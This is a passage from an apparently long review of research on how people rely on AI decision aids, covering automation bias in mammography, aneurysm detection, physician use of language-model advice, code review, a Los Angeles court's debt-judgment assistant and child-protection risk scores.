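Hedman and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both measures. When participants' first diagnosis was wrong and the suggestion was correct, they gave the right answer 784 times out of 1,530, or 51%. When their first diagnosis was right and the suggestion was wrong, they kept their answer 148 times out of 322, or 46%. These rates add up to 97%, close to the 100% expected if participants could not tell good suggestions from bad. However, the counts imply that participants were right on 78% of the images with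 correct suggestions, and elsewhere the article reports 83%. Their relative AI reliance may therefore have been higher than 51%.

The counts also include 284 times when someone abandoned a right answer even though the AI's suggestion supported it. Even if that number is too high, some of these changes must have had nothing to do with following the AI. People are inconsistent when they judge the same image twice, and this affects both ratios.

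### Stated trust and acceptance

Asking reviewers how far they trust each finding would take much less work. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) compared such ratings with behavior. The researchers gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation drafted by a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on a scale that combined trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it.

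Participants gave wrong recommendations trust ratings that were on average 0.77 points lower than those for correct ones, after adjustment for other factors. Yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections; without these, the figures are 52% and 13%. Participants could partly distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 1, but they leaned toward accepting. A hospital that looked only at the trust ratings might have concluded that its staff were recognizing the bad advice.

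The experiment does not show that individual nurses accepted advice they distrusted, because the researchers compared averages and did not test how trust and acceptance were related within each person. Participants also did not give an unaided answer first. Some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it alone, so we can't calculate either ratio or say how much harm the advice did. The conditions were also unusual, because the AI was wrong more than half the time and participants learned after every case whether it had been right. This should have made them more cautious than they would be at work.

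Trust ratings carry some information about behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. In the radiography study, both students and radiographers trusted the AI less at the end than at the start, even though their overall accuracy had risen from 52% to 61%. Questionnaires can help explain why reviewers accept or reject findings, but evaluators still have to record what reviewers do.

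### One session, several verdicts

Researchers do not agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of them judged reliance only by the finding and the final decision, and another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which also takes the first answer into account. The choice makes a large difference to the attorney's results:

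| What the study counts | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 12 of 15 wrong findings (80%) | 6 of 85 correct findings (7%) |
| Only findings that could have changed a right answer to wrong, or wrong to right | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

The first row includes seven cases in which she and the tool were both wrong from the start, so it attributes mistakes she had already made to the tool. The second row leaves those cases out, but it therefore misses any case in which a wrong finding stopped her from reconsidering. The remaining two studies used a third set of terms, which Hedman and colleagues also adopted. In these terms, a reviewer who corrects a mistake with the tool's help shows "beneficial over-reliance", while most other researchers would call that reliance appropriate.

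There is no consensus on when reliance becomes excessive, either. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three tests that researchers have used, and they give different answers for our attorney:

- Does she accept findings more often than the tool is right? Yes, 91% against 85%.
- Does she accept wrong findings more often than correct ones? No, 80% against 93%.
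- When she and the tool disagree, does she accept wrong findings more often than correct ones? Yes, but only just, 62.5% against 60%.

Raees and Papangelis probably understate the confusion, because their review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and that most involved a choice with a fixed right answer. Researchers have therefore hardly tested these measures on experts, or on drafts and summaries, where a reviewer may keep one sentence, rewrite the next and overlook another.

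Until the field settles on a standard, evaluators can avoid most of the problem by publishing the raw counts. The reviewer's first answer, the AI's finding and the reviewer's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. With the count for each, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. They can also check the counts against the reported accuracy, which reveals the discrepancy in the eardrum study.

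### How asking for a first answer changes behavior

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice, since most of the reliance measures require that first decision. But asking for it can change how people respond to the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they made their own assessment first.

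One likely reason is that people are reluctant to give up a first opinion, as the ultrasound researchers suspected. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5. When the AI then disagreed, their odds of adopting its answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence. The analysis covered only 206 decisions by 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it. But if the pattern holds for attorneys, a sequential test will make them look more independent of the AI than they will be at work.

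The first answer may also stop being unaided. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of their diagnostic tool could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. An attorney who has seen the tool flag 30 expired debts may start to suspect expired debts everywhere. The ratios miss this influence on the first answers she gives late in the session. Evaluators can check for it by giving the same cases to a group that never sees the tool.

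Researchers can also measure influence without asking for a first answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares clinicians who saw AI advice with others who did not. Some of the advice listed treatment plans to consider. When the listed plans were poor, clinicians who saw the list chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided clinicians. This difference of 16 percentage points estimates how often the advice led a clinician to choose a poor plan. When the listed plans were good, the share rose from 29.7% without the list to 57.2% with it. The two increases were not significantly different.

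A comparison like this cannot show which clinicians changed their minds, or whether some moved in the opposite direction. A court that wants both kinds of information could run its main study with the findings displayed exactly as they would be at work, then hold a smaller, separate session in which reviewers answer once before they see the findings.

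## What reviewers do when a finding is wrong or missing

A court or clinic that adopts an AI tool relies on its reviewers to catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well experts do this, mostly in medicine, by showing them findings known to be wrong or incomplete.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

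| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The wrong suggestions probably did less harm than these gaps imply. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so there are no unaided ratings to compare with, and the correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the third column. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the correct ones raised it by 20. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use. In addition, no patient's care depended on the answers.

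A more recent study in Milan counted how often radiologists changed their decisions after seeing deliberately altered advice, which is closer to the harm a hospital would want to measure. They followed this advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

The Dratsch experiment always gave readers a suggestion to accept or reject, but a tool can also fail by missing a finding. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong suggestions with missing ones, using real commercial software. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with software that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. It displayed every region that scored at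 least 10.

The researchers deliberately chose many mammograms that the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in 14 others, according to tissue results or three years of follow-up. Of the rest, it correctly flagged 26 cancers and left 6 healthy cases unmarked.

| What the software did | What the median reader got right | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 71% | 39% |
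| Raised a false alarm | Healthy cases cleared (specificity) | 21% | 39% |

Each group had 14 mammograms, so of the cancers the software missed, the median reader caught 10 without it but only 5 or 6 with it. Both changes in the table were statistically significant.

The second row is surprising because readers did better with a false alarm on the screen than with no software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which the software marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without the software, but only two did with it.

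One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can inspect a marked region and reject it, but has nothing to inspect when the AI marks nothing. The scores may also have contributed, since a reader who was already worried about a spot might relax when she sees that it scores only 10 out of 100.

A third explanation is that readers became less willing to call anyone back for more tests. The share of healthy women they would have wrongly called back fell from 79% to 61%, and the share they caught of the cancers the software missed fell from 71% to 39%. In signal detection theory, a stricter criterion would produce both changes. The software may have caused that shift, but readers always did the unaided session first, so familiarity with the test could have contributed. The software left only six healthy cases unmarked, which is too few to settle the question.

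The researchers suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They add that vendors should do this without increasing the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These goals conflict because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to display regions with lower scores, which adds marks. A vendor that wants to meet both will probably need a more accurate model.

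### Where reviewers look

A reader who misses a cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and thought it harmless. Designers would address these problems differently, and eye tracking can help tell them apart.

Taib and colleagues recorded how often and how long readers' eyes paused on the image. For cancers that the software missed, readers paused 0.47 times per second unaided and 0.44 times with the software. For false alarms, the average pause shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Eye movements did not change measurably when the software was right. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers concluded that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area, and reviewed false alarms more superficially.

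The changes are small, however. Over a 25-second reading, 0.47 pauses per second comes to about 12 pauses, and 0.44 comes to 11. A difference of one pause is unlikely to explain four or five additional missed cancers. An average rate also doesn't show whether the reader ever looked at the tumor.

In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately overall, although RSNA reports no measurable change in average sensitivity or specificity. The researchers describe this search pattern as more efficient, which it is when the software has marked the area containing the cancer, but it leaves readers less time to find a cancer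 elsewhere.

Findings in text can steer people too. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's new code and lists its problems, much as an attorney looks for defects in a file. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them, for a total of 72 reviews. The developers worked under three conditions:

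- **Unaided.** They started from the code alone.
- **With a real AI review.** They started from comments written by GPT-4, which they could keep, change or delete.
- **With a complete review.** They started from a list of every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves but presented it as AI output.

Unaided developers commented on widely different parts of the code, while those who began with a review mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned. GPT-4's comments helped them find more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones. Even the complete list of problems saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

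The experiment did not show that GPT-4's review caused developers to miss serious problems they would have found unaided. But steering reviewers' attention could do more harm when two people review the same case. Suppose two attorneys each miss 30% of defects. If they search independently, only 9% of defects will get past both of them (0.3 × 0.3). If the tool sends them to the same pages and they overlook the same defects, 30% will get past both.

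### Wrong advice from a language model

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial to test whether physicians trained in AI would still follow bad advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

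The physicians could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received then scored the answers.

| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
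|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that accounts for other factors that might affect the scores. Both are legitimate, but the adjusted difference depends on the choice of model, so quoting it as the raw difference is misleading.

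These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the flawed cases would be about twice as large, or 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. The groups may also have differed on the error-free cases, though, because a physician who noticed one error might have started to reject sound advice.

The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. If these physicians would have scored 70% alone, the advice helped them on balance even with errors in half the cases. If they would have scored 80%, it hurt them. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether the training made them more careful. (The same group later ran a trial of nudges meant to reduce the effect.)

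### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would mislead physicians in this way. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may well pursue it too. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result.

The best evidence for their view is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that much of the effect comes from how people take advice in general, though one experiment can't rule out a modest difference between the two sources. The Pakistani trial can't test the objection because all its advice came from the same AI system.

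The objection applies less clearly to missing findings. The readers in the mammography study received no false statement about the cancers the software missed. They may have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was clear, and perhaps they would have done the same if a colleague had left it unmarked. Researchers could test this by telling half the readers that a colleague had made the marks.

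Even if Zwaan and colleagues are right about the cause, wrong findings can do harm, as they did in the eardrum and sepsis studies. Reviewers also get advice from a tool far more often than from a colleague. A tool that misreads one creditor's statements may misread them for every attorney in the court, while two colleagues will usually make different mistakes.

### Errors in drafts

A reviewer who edits a draft has to notice any errors and then correct them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

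For each of the four flawed drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the problem adequately, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed draft unchanged. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload.

Evaluators shouldn't treat an edit as proof that someone has checked a draft. For each flawed draft, at least 13 physicians left the error in place, but no more than nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited it and still missed the error.

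The study used only four errors, and other errors might be easier to spot. It also had no group that wrote its own replies, so we don't know how often physicians leave out important things when they answer 18 messages from scratch.

People do not always accept what an AI system writes. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported. But *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of real software projects, found that 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments led to a code change, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of the developers who answered the question said they had dismissed AI comments or flagged them as unhelpful.

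Effort may explain the difference. In the experiment, a developer could keep a comment by doing nothing, while in a real project someone has to rewrite the code. If people tend to choose the easier option, they will over-rely on findings that let them finish and under-rely on findings that create more work. The Los Angeles attorneys might then accept a wrong "Satisfied" more readily than a wrong "Not Satisfied", since only the second requires them to write up a defect. Nobody has tested this on them, but evaluators can do so by planting wrong findings of both kinds.

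### When confidence rises and accuracy doesn't

Reviewers would be safer if wrong findings made them feel unsure. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads a child's records, underlines sentences matching the criteria for autism and suggests whether the child has it. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without. They also rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident).

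| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy assisted | Confidence unaided | Confidence assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 65% | 55% | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Training complete | 68% | 59% | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| All | 67% | 57% | 1.09 | 1.33 |

The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The rise in confidence narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.058), although it is described as significant in the article's discussion. The study therefore doesn't establish that the software made clinicians less accurate or more confident, but there is no sign that their accuracy rose with their confidence.

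Confidence was also no lower when the software was wrong, averaging 1.40 with wrong suggestions and 1.31 with correct ones. A clinic that sent only low-confidence decisions for a second opinion would probably have missed many of the mistakes. The eardrum study's results were consistent with this.

Clinicians in training were right 69% of the time when the software was right, but in none of their four decisions when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians got four of their six decisions right when the software was wrong. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it is based on only ten decisions on two cases and could easily disappear in a larger study.

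In one of those two cases, the researchers had also accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Four of the six clinicians who used the software reached the wrong answer, as did three of the six who worked unaided. The scoring is also questionable, because the clinicians were deciding whether to refer a child for an autism evaluation, and it can be sensible to refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

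### How much experience helps

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment erred less often than their junior colleagues, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Other studies suggest that the benefit of experience depends on the kind of error.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test of commercial software that marks aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Nine radiologists rated the same ten false alarms with and without the software's marks. The table gives the share of ratings in which they were certain there was no aneurysm.

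| Experience | Unaided | With the false alarm marked |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

The residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, compared with 9 when they worked without the software. But they also gained the most from it, finding all of the real aneurysms with its help and 69% without it. A hospital that withheld the tool from residents to protect them from false alarms would lose that benefit.

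*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar pattern in breast imaging. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well with them as with correct estimates.

But half of the mammography readers who overlooked so many cancers when the software missed them had at least 14 years' experience. Experience may therefore protect reviewers better against a wrong finding they can see than against a missing one. Most of the false alarms in the aneurysm study were harmless loops or widenings in the arteries, which a specialist can recognize once she looks at them, but her knowledge can't help with a spot she never examines. These studies used different tools and tasks, so a proper test would give both kinds of error to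 both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study worried little about what the software might miss, because they assumed that the manufacturer had designed it to catch nearly everything. The researchers had not selected any cases in which it missed an aneurysm, so the study can't show whether that trust was safe. Two radiologists also said that the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up on a marked finding even if they didn't believe it. More experience won't solve that problem, which could also arise in a court if attorneys had to justify every finding they overruled but not the ones they accepted.

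### Time pressure

Giving reviewers more time does not guarantee that they will check a finding. The physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. None of the main experiments described here compared people working under different time limits, so we can't use them to estimate how much worse the Los Angeles attorneys would do at four minutes a case.

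AI can also add to the pressure on reviewers by giving them more work to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, one developer said that so many large code changes were arriving that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. A reviewer with that workload may rely more heavily on AI comments when he has little time to verify them.

### Rare errors and better tools

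Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a usable tool would make. Findings were wrong or missing in 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the later mammograms in the Dratsch experiment, 47% of the mammograms in the study by Taib and colleagues, and half the cases for one group in Pakistan. That many errors can make reviewers wary. At work, they may see hundreds of correct findings before a wrong one and could be less prepared for it.

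Research on rare diseases gives some reason to expect that reviewers will miss more of a tool's errors when those errors are rare. Clinicians in the prevalence experiment missed more cancers when cancer was rare, and Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, made the same point to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). But spotting a tumor is a different task from questioning a tool's finding, and these experiments did not test whether rarity affects both in the same way.

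A more accurate tool could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Reviewers may pay less attention because they seldom find anything wrong. The errors may also be harder in themselves, because developers will have fixed the obvious ones first. But this doesn't necessarily make the better tool more dangerous, as some invented numbers show:

| Share of findings that are wrong | Share of wrong findings that reviewers accept | Wrong findings accepted per 1,000 |
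|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40 |
| 5% | 60% | 30 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 2% | 100% | 20 |

If the tool's error rate halves, more errors get through only if reviewers become more than twice as likely to accept an error. Compared with the first row, any tool that is wrong less than 4% of the time will let fewer errors through, even if reviewers accept everything. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a tool that made fewer mistakes overall but missed more expired debts could still be worse.

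Evaluators could test how reviewers respond to rarer errors by giving two groups the same 10 wrong findings, one group among 50 cases and the other among 500. If the second group accepts more of them, rarity is a likely cause. Fatigue could be another, which evaluators can check for by placing some of the errors early. At four minutes a case, 500 cases would take each reviewer more than 33 hours, which may explain why such tests are uncommon.

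A tool that people have learned to trust can also get worse. Hall reports that Clauser, in an editorial on the mammography study, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook changes in its performance after a software update. Suppose reviewers accept every finding from the tool in the last row, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 10%. They would then accept 100 wrong findings per 1,000, more than twice as many as the warier reviewers in the first row. Clauser proposes that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, so that detecting such a change doesn't depend on reviewers who have come to trust the tool.

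## Whether assistance improves decisions overall

Reviewers who accept some of a tool's mistakes may still decide better with it than without it, because its correct findings can prevent more errors than its wrong ones cause. Whether the tool helps overall depends on its quality, the task and how well the reviewers do the work alone.

### Two different tests

Assisted reviewers can do better than unaided reviewers but still do worse than the tool alone, so the two comparisons are separate tests. Suppose attorneys are right 80% of the time by themselves, the tool is right 95% of the time, and attorneys with the tool are right 88% of the time. The tool has raised the attorneys' accuracy by 8 percentage points, but always accepting its answer would have raised it by 15.

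That result would mean that better training or a clearer screen might be more useful to the court than a more accurate model. It wouldn't justify removing the attorneys, because the law may require a person to decide, and attorneys may notice things that the reference standard doesn't cover.

Older experiments mostly gave this kind of result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small.

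Results varied widely around the average. The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it. Combinations also did worse when the task was to make a decision than when it was to create something, such as a text. Most of these experiments predate today's language models, so their results are a poor guide to how large the effects are now.

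### The Los Angeles court study

Worledge and colleagues say theirs may be the first study of AI assistance on a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. Their audit had already shown that the court needed help. The court should never have granted 4% of the judgments, another 10% of the cases called for a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first.

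To check a requirement, the assistant converts the scanned file to text and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant. GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, copies the passages needed. Ordinary software then searches the original file for each passage and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation from the remaining passages. This prevents invented quotes, but it doesn't help if the assistant never retrieves the right page.

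The researchers used 20 of the 188 audited cases to develop the assistant and kept the other 168 for testing. They recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session, which began with 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups had the same checklist, files and ten-minute timer, so the checklist can't explain the difference between them. If a student ran out of time, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

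| Requirement | Unaided students | Assistant alone | Assisted students | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
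| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request does not exceed the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for every requirement except the owners of the debt and the debtor's agreement.

Across all seven requirements, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The abstract reports this as a 6.0% improvement because 5.3 is 6.0% of the unaided students' score. The result can also be described as a drop of almost half in the error rate, from about 12% to 6%. All three descriptions are correct, so a court comparing products should ask vendors for the accuracy figures with and without assistance.

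Students with the assistant also spent 12.8 fewer seconds (25.9%) on each requirement, which implies a drop from about 49 seconds to 37. They still needed more than four minutes to check seven requirements, while the court's attorneys check over a dozen in about that time.

The overall gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the analysis may overstate the certainty. The article describes comparing evaluations of the same case, but it doesn't mention adjusting for each student reviewing many cases. With 12 cases per student, the design effect would be 1.55 if the ICC were 0.05, and the gain in accuracy would probably still be significant. It is also unclear why the analysis includes only 408 evaluations (204 per group), when 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792.

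### Fewer false alarms, and a few more defects caught

Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound cases. For the payment date, the published rates imply that unaided students caught 29 of 32 defects but also rejected about 42 sound cases. Assisted students caught 31 defects and rejected about 23 sound cases. By the formula given earlier, d′ rose from about 2.0 to 3.0 with assistance, so students were better at telling sound cases from defective ones.

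On the last requirement in the table, assisted students caught 17 of the 18 requests that asked for too much money, while unaided students caught 11. But assisted students also wrongly rejected about 18 sound requests instead of 13, so accuracy rose by only one point. A court that considers it worse to overcharge a debtor than to delay a creditor might value the assistant most for this requirement. The researchers warn, however, that the difference comes down to one or two cases.

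There is even less evidence about the defects that should stop a judgment altogether. Only 11 evaluations in each group involved one, and the number caught rose from 8 to 9.

To look for over-reliance, the researchers checked how often each group answered correctly in cases where the assistant's finding was wrong. Assisted students corrected most of the wrong findings, but generally did slightly worse than unaided students on the same questions. This affected only a few cases per requirement, and the benefit from correct findings was larger. Because the test compares groups, it can't show which students changed their minds.

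Assisted students also scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. This would be complementary performance, which did not appear in most earlier experiments, but the researchers have not shown that the advantage is statistically significant. They suggest that students and the assistant made different errors and so could correct each other.

### What the court can expect

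The students were less experienced than court staff and much stricter. Of the 92 requests the researchers sampled, 6 had major defects, but the court had rejected none for failing the requirements in the audit. The unaided students rejected 8 of 11 cases with major defects. If attorneys currently miss most of these defects, the assistant has more room to help them, but only if they take its warnings seriously.

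The researchers also replaced defendants' names with ones associated with different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The researchers tested only the assistant, so we don't know whether reviewers would treat its findings differently for defendants from different groups.

Four hours is too short to show what happens once the assistant becomes routine. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

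### A risk score in child protection

Two randomized trials in child protection tested scores in real cases and followed what happened to the children. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about six social workers meet each morning to discuss reports of abuse or neglect. The teams investigate about 30% of the reports, and families usually hear nothing about the rest.

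The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new report. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, but the algorithm summarized it in a number.

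The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Researchers randomly assigned each household, so a child who was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams could see the score for only one group. They were free to ignore it, but their notes show they consulted it at least 73% of the time.

The researchers used hospital records from the whole state, so they could follow every child, whether or not the team had investigated. This avoided the selective labels problem. Random assignment made the two groups of children similar, so the researchers didn't have to judge whether any particular decision was right.

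Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 29%, from about 21 per 100 children to 15. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 6% to 51%, so the score probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result comes from the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, because the others had little time for injuries to appear before the trial ended. The researchers had not planned this restriction, though they report that the result also holds for the full sample.

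A combined index of five hospital outcomes, which the researchers had named in advance, also improved. Taken separately, only the fall in injuries was significant at the 5% level, and there was no clear change in the rare admissions that doctors had explicitly coded as maltreatment. Admissions for cancer and COVID, which the score should not affect, did not change, which makes it less likely that families in one group had stopped going to the hospital.

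### How a score can help without being followed

The teams changed which children they investigated within each range of scores. They didn't investigate more children with high scores, and the total number of investigations stayed about the same.

When teams could see the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Both results suggest that teams became better at picking out children in danger.

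Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers to concentrate on information it left out. For example, if a teacher reports a bruise on a child whose family has been reported a dozen times, a team without the score may spend much of its attention piecing together those earlier reports. The score gives the team a rough summary of them, so it can concentrate on what the teacher saw and who is looking after the child now. The teams' notes support this account, since workers with the score paid more attention to new details in the report, to custody and to the other children in the family. The benefit was also concentrated in the more complex cases.

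The meetings did not become measurably shorter, so workers seem to have redirected their effort instead of saving time. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from notes and later outcomes and did not randomly vary what the teams discussed.

The algorithm never decided cases alone, so the researchers estimated the best result it could have achieved. Teams with the score seemed to do at least as well, though the estimates are imprecise. The researchers also concluded that requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not help, because workers were already identifying high-scoring children who would later come to little harm.

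The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that could see it investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the true size of the change could be quite different.

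### A different response in Northampton County

In the second trial, supervisors did act on the highest scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for those at lower risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

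Some of the difference may arise because the supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, while the Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate. A new report can be so serious, or so minor, that the family's history hardly affects whether someone should visit. History may matter more when a supervisor is choosing how much help a family needs.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A drop in later reports could mean that children were safer, but reports also depend on who sees a child and decides to call. Hospital admissions for injuries measure harm more directly. A foster-care placement may protect a child, but it is a drastic step for the family, so an agency should count it as a harm as well as a possible benefit.

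Both trials suggest that a score can improve outcomes while people still make the final decision, but they conflict on how closely people should follow the score. An agency that judged its staff by how often they acted on high scores would have rated the Colorado teams as failing to use the tool, even though children in the group with scores had fewer injuries.

### A chatbot for benefits caseworkers

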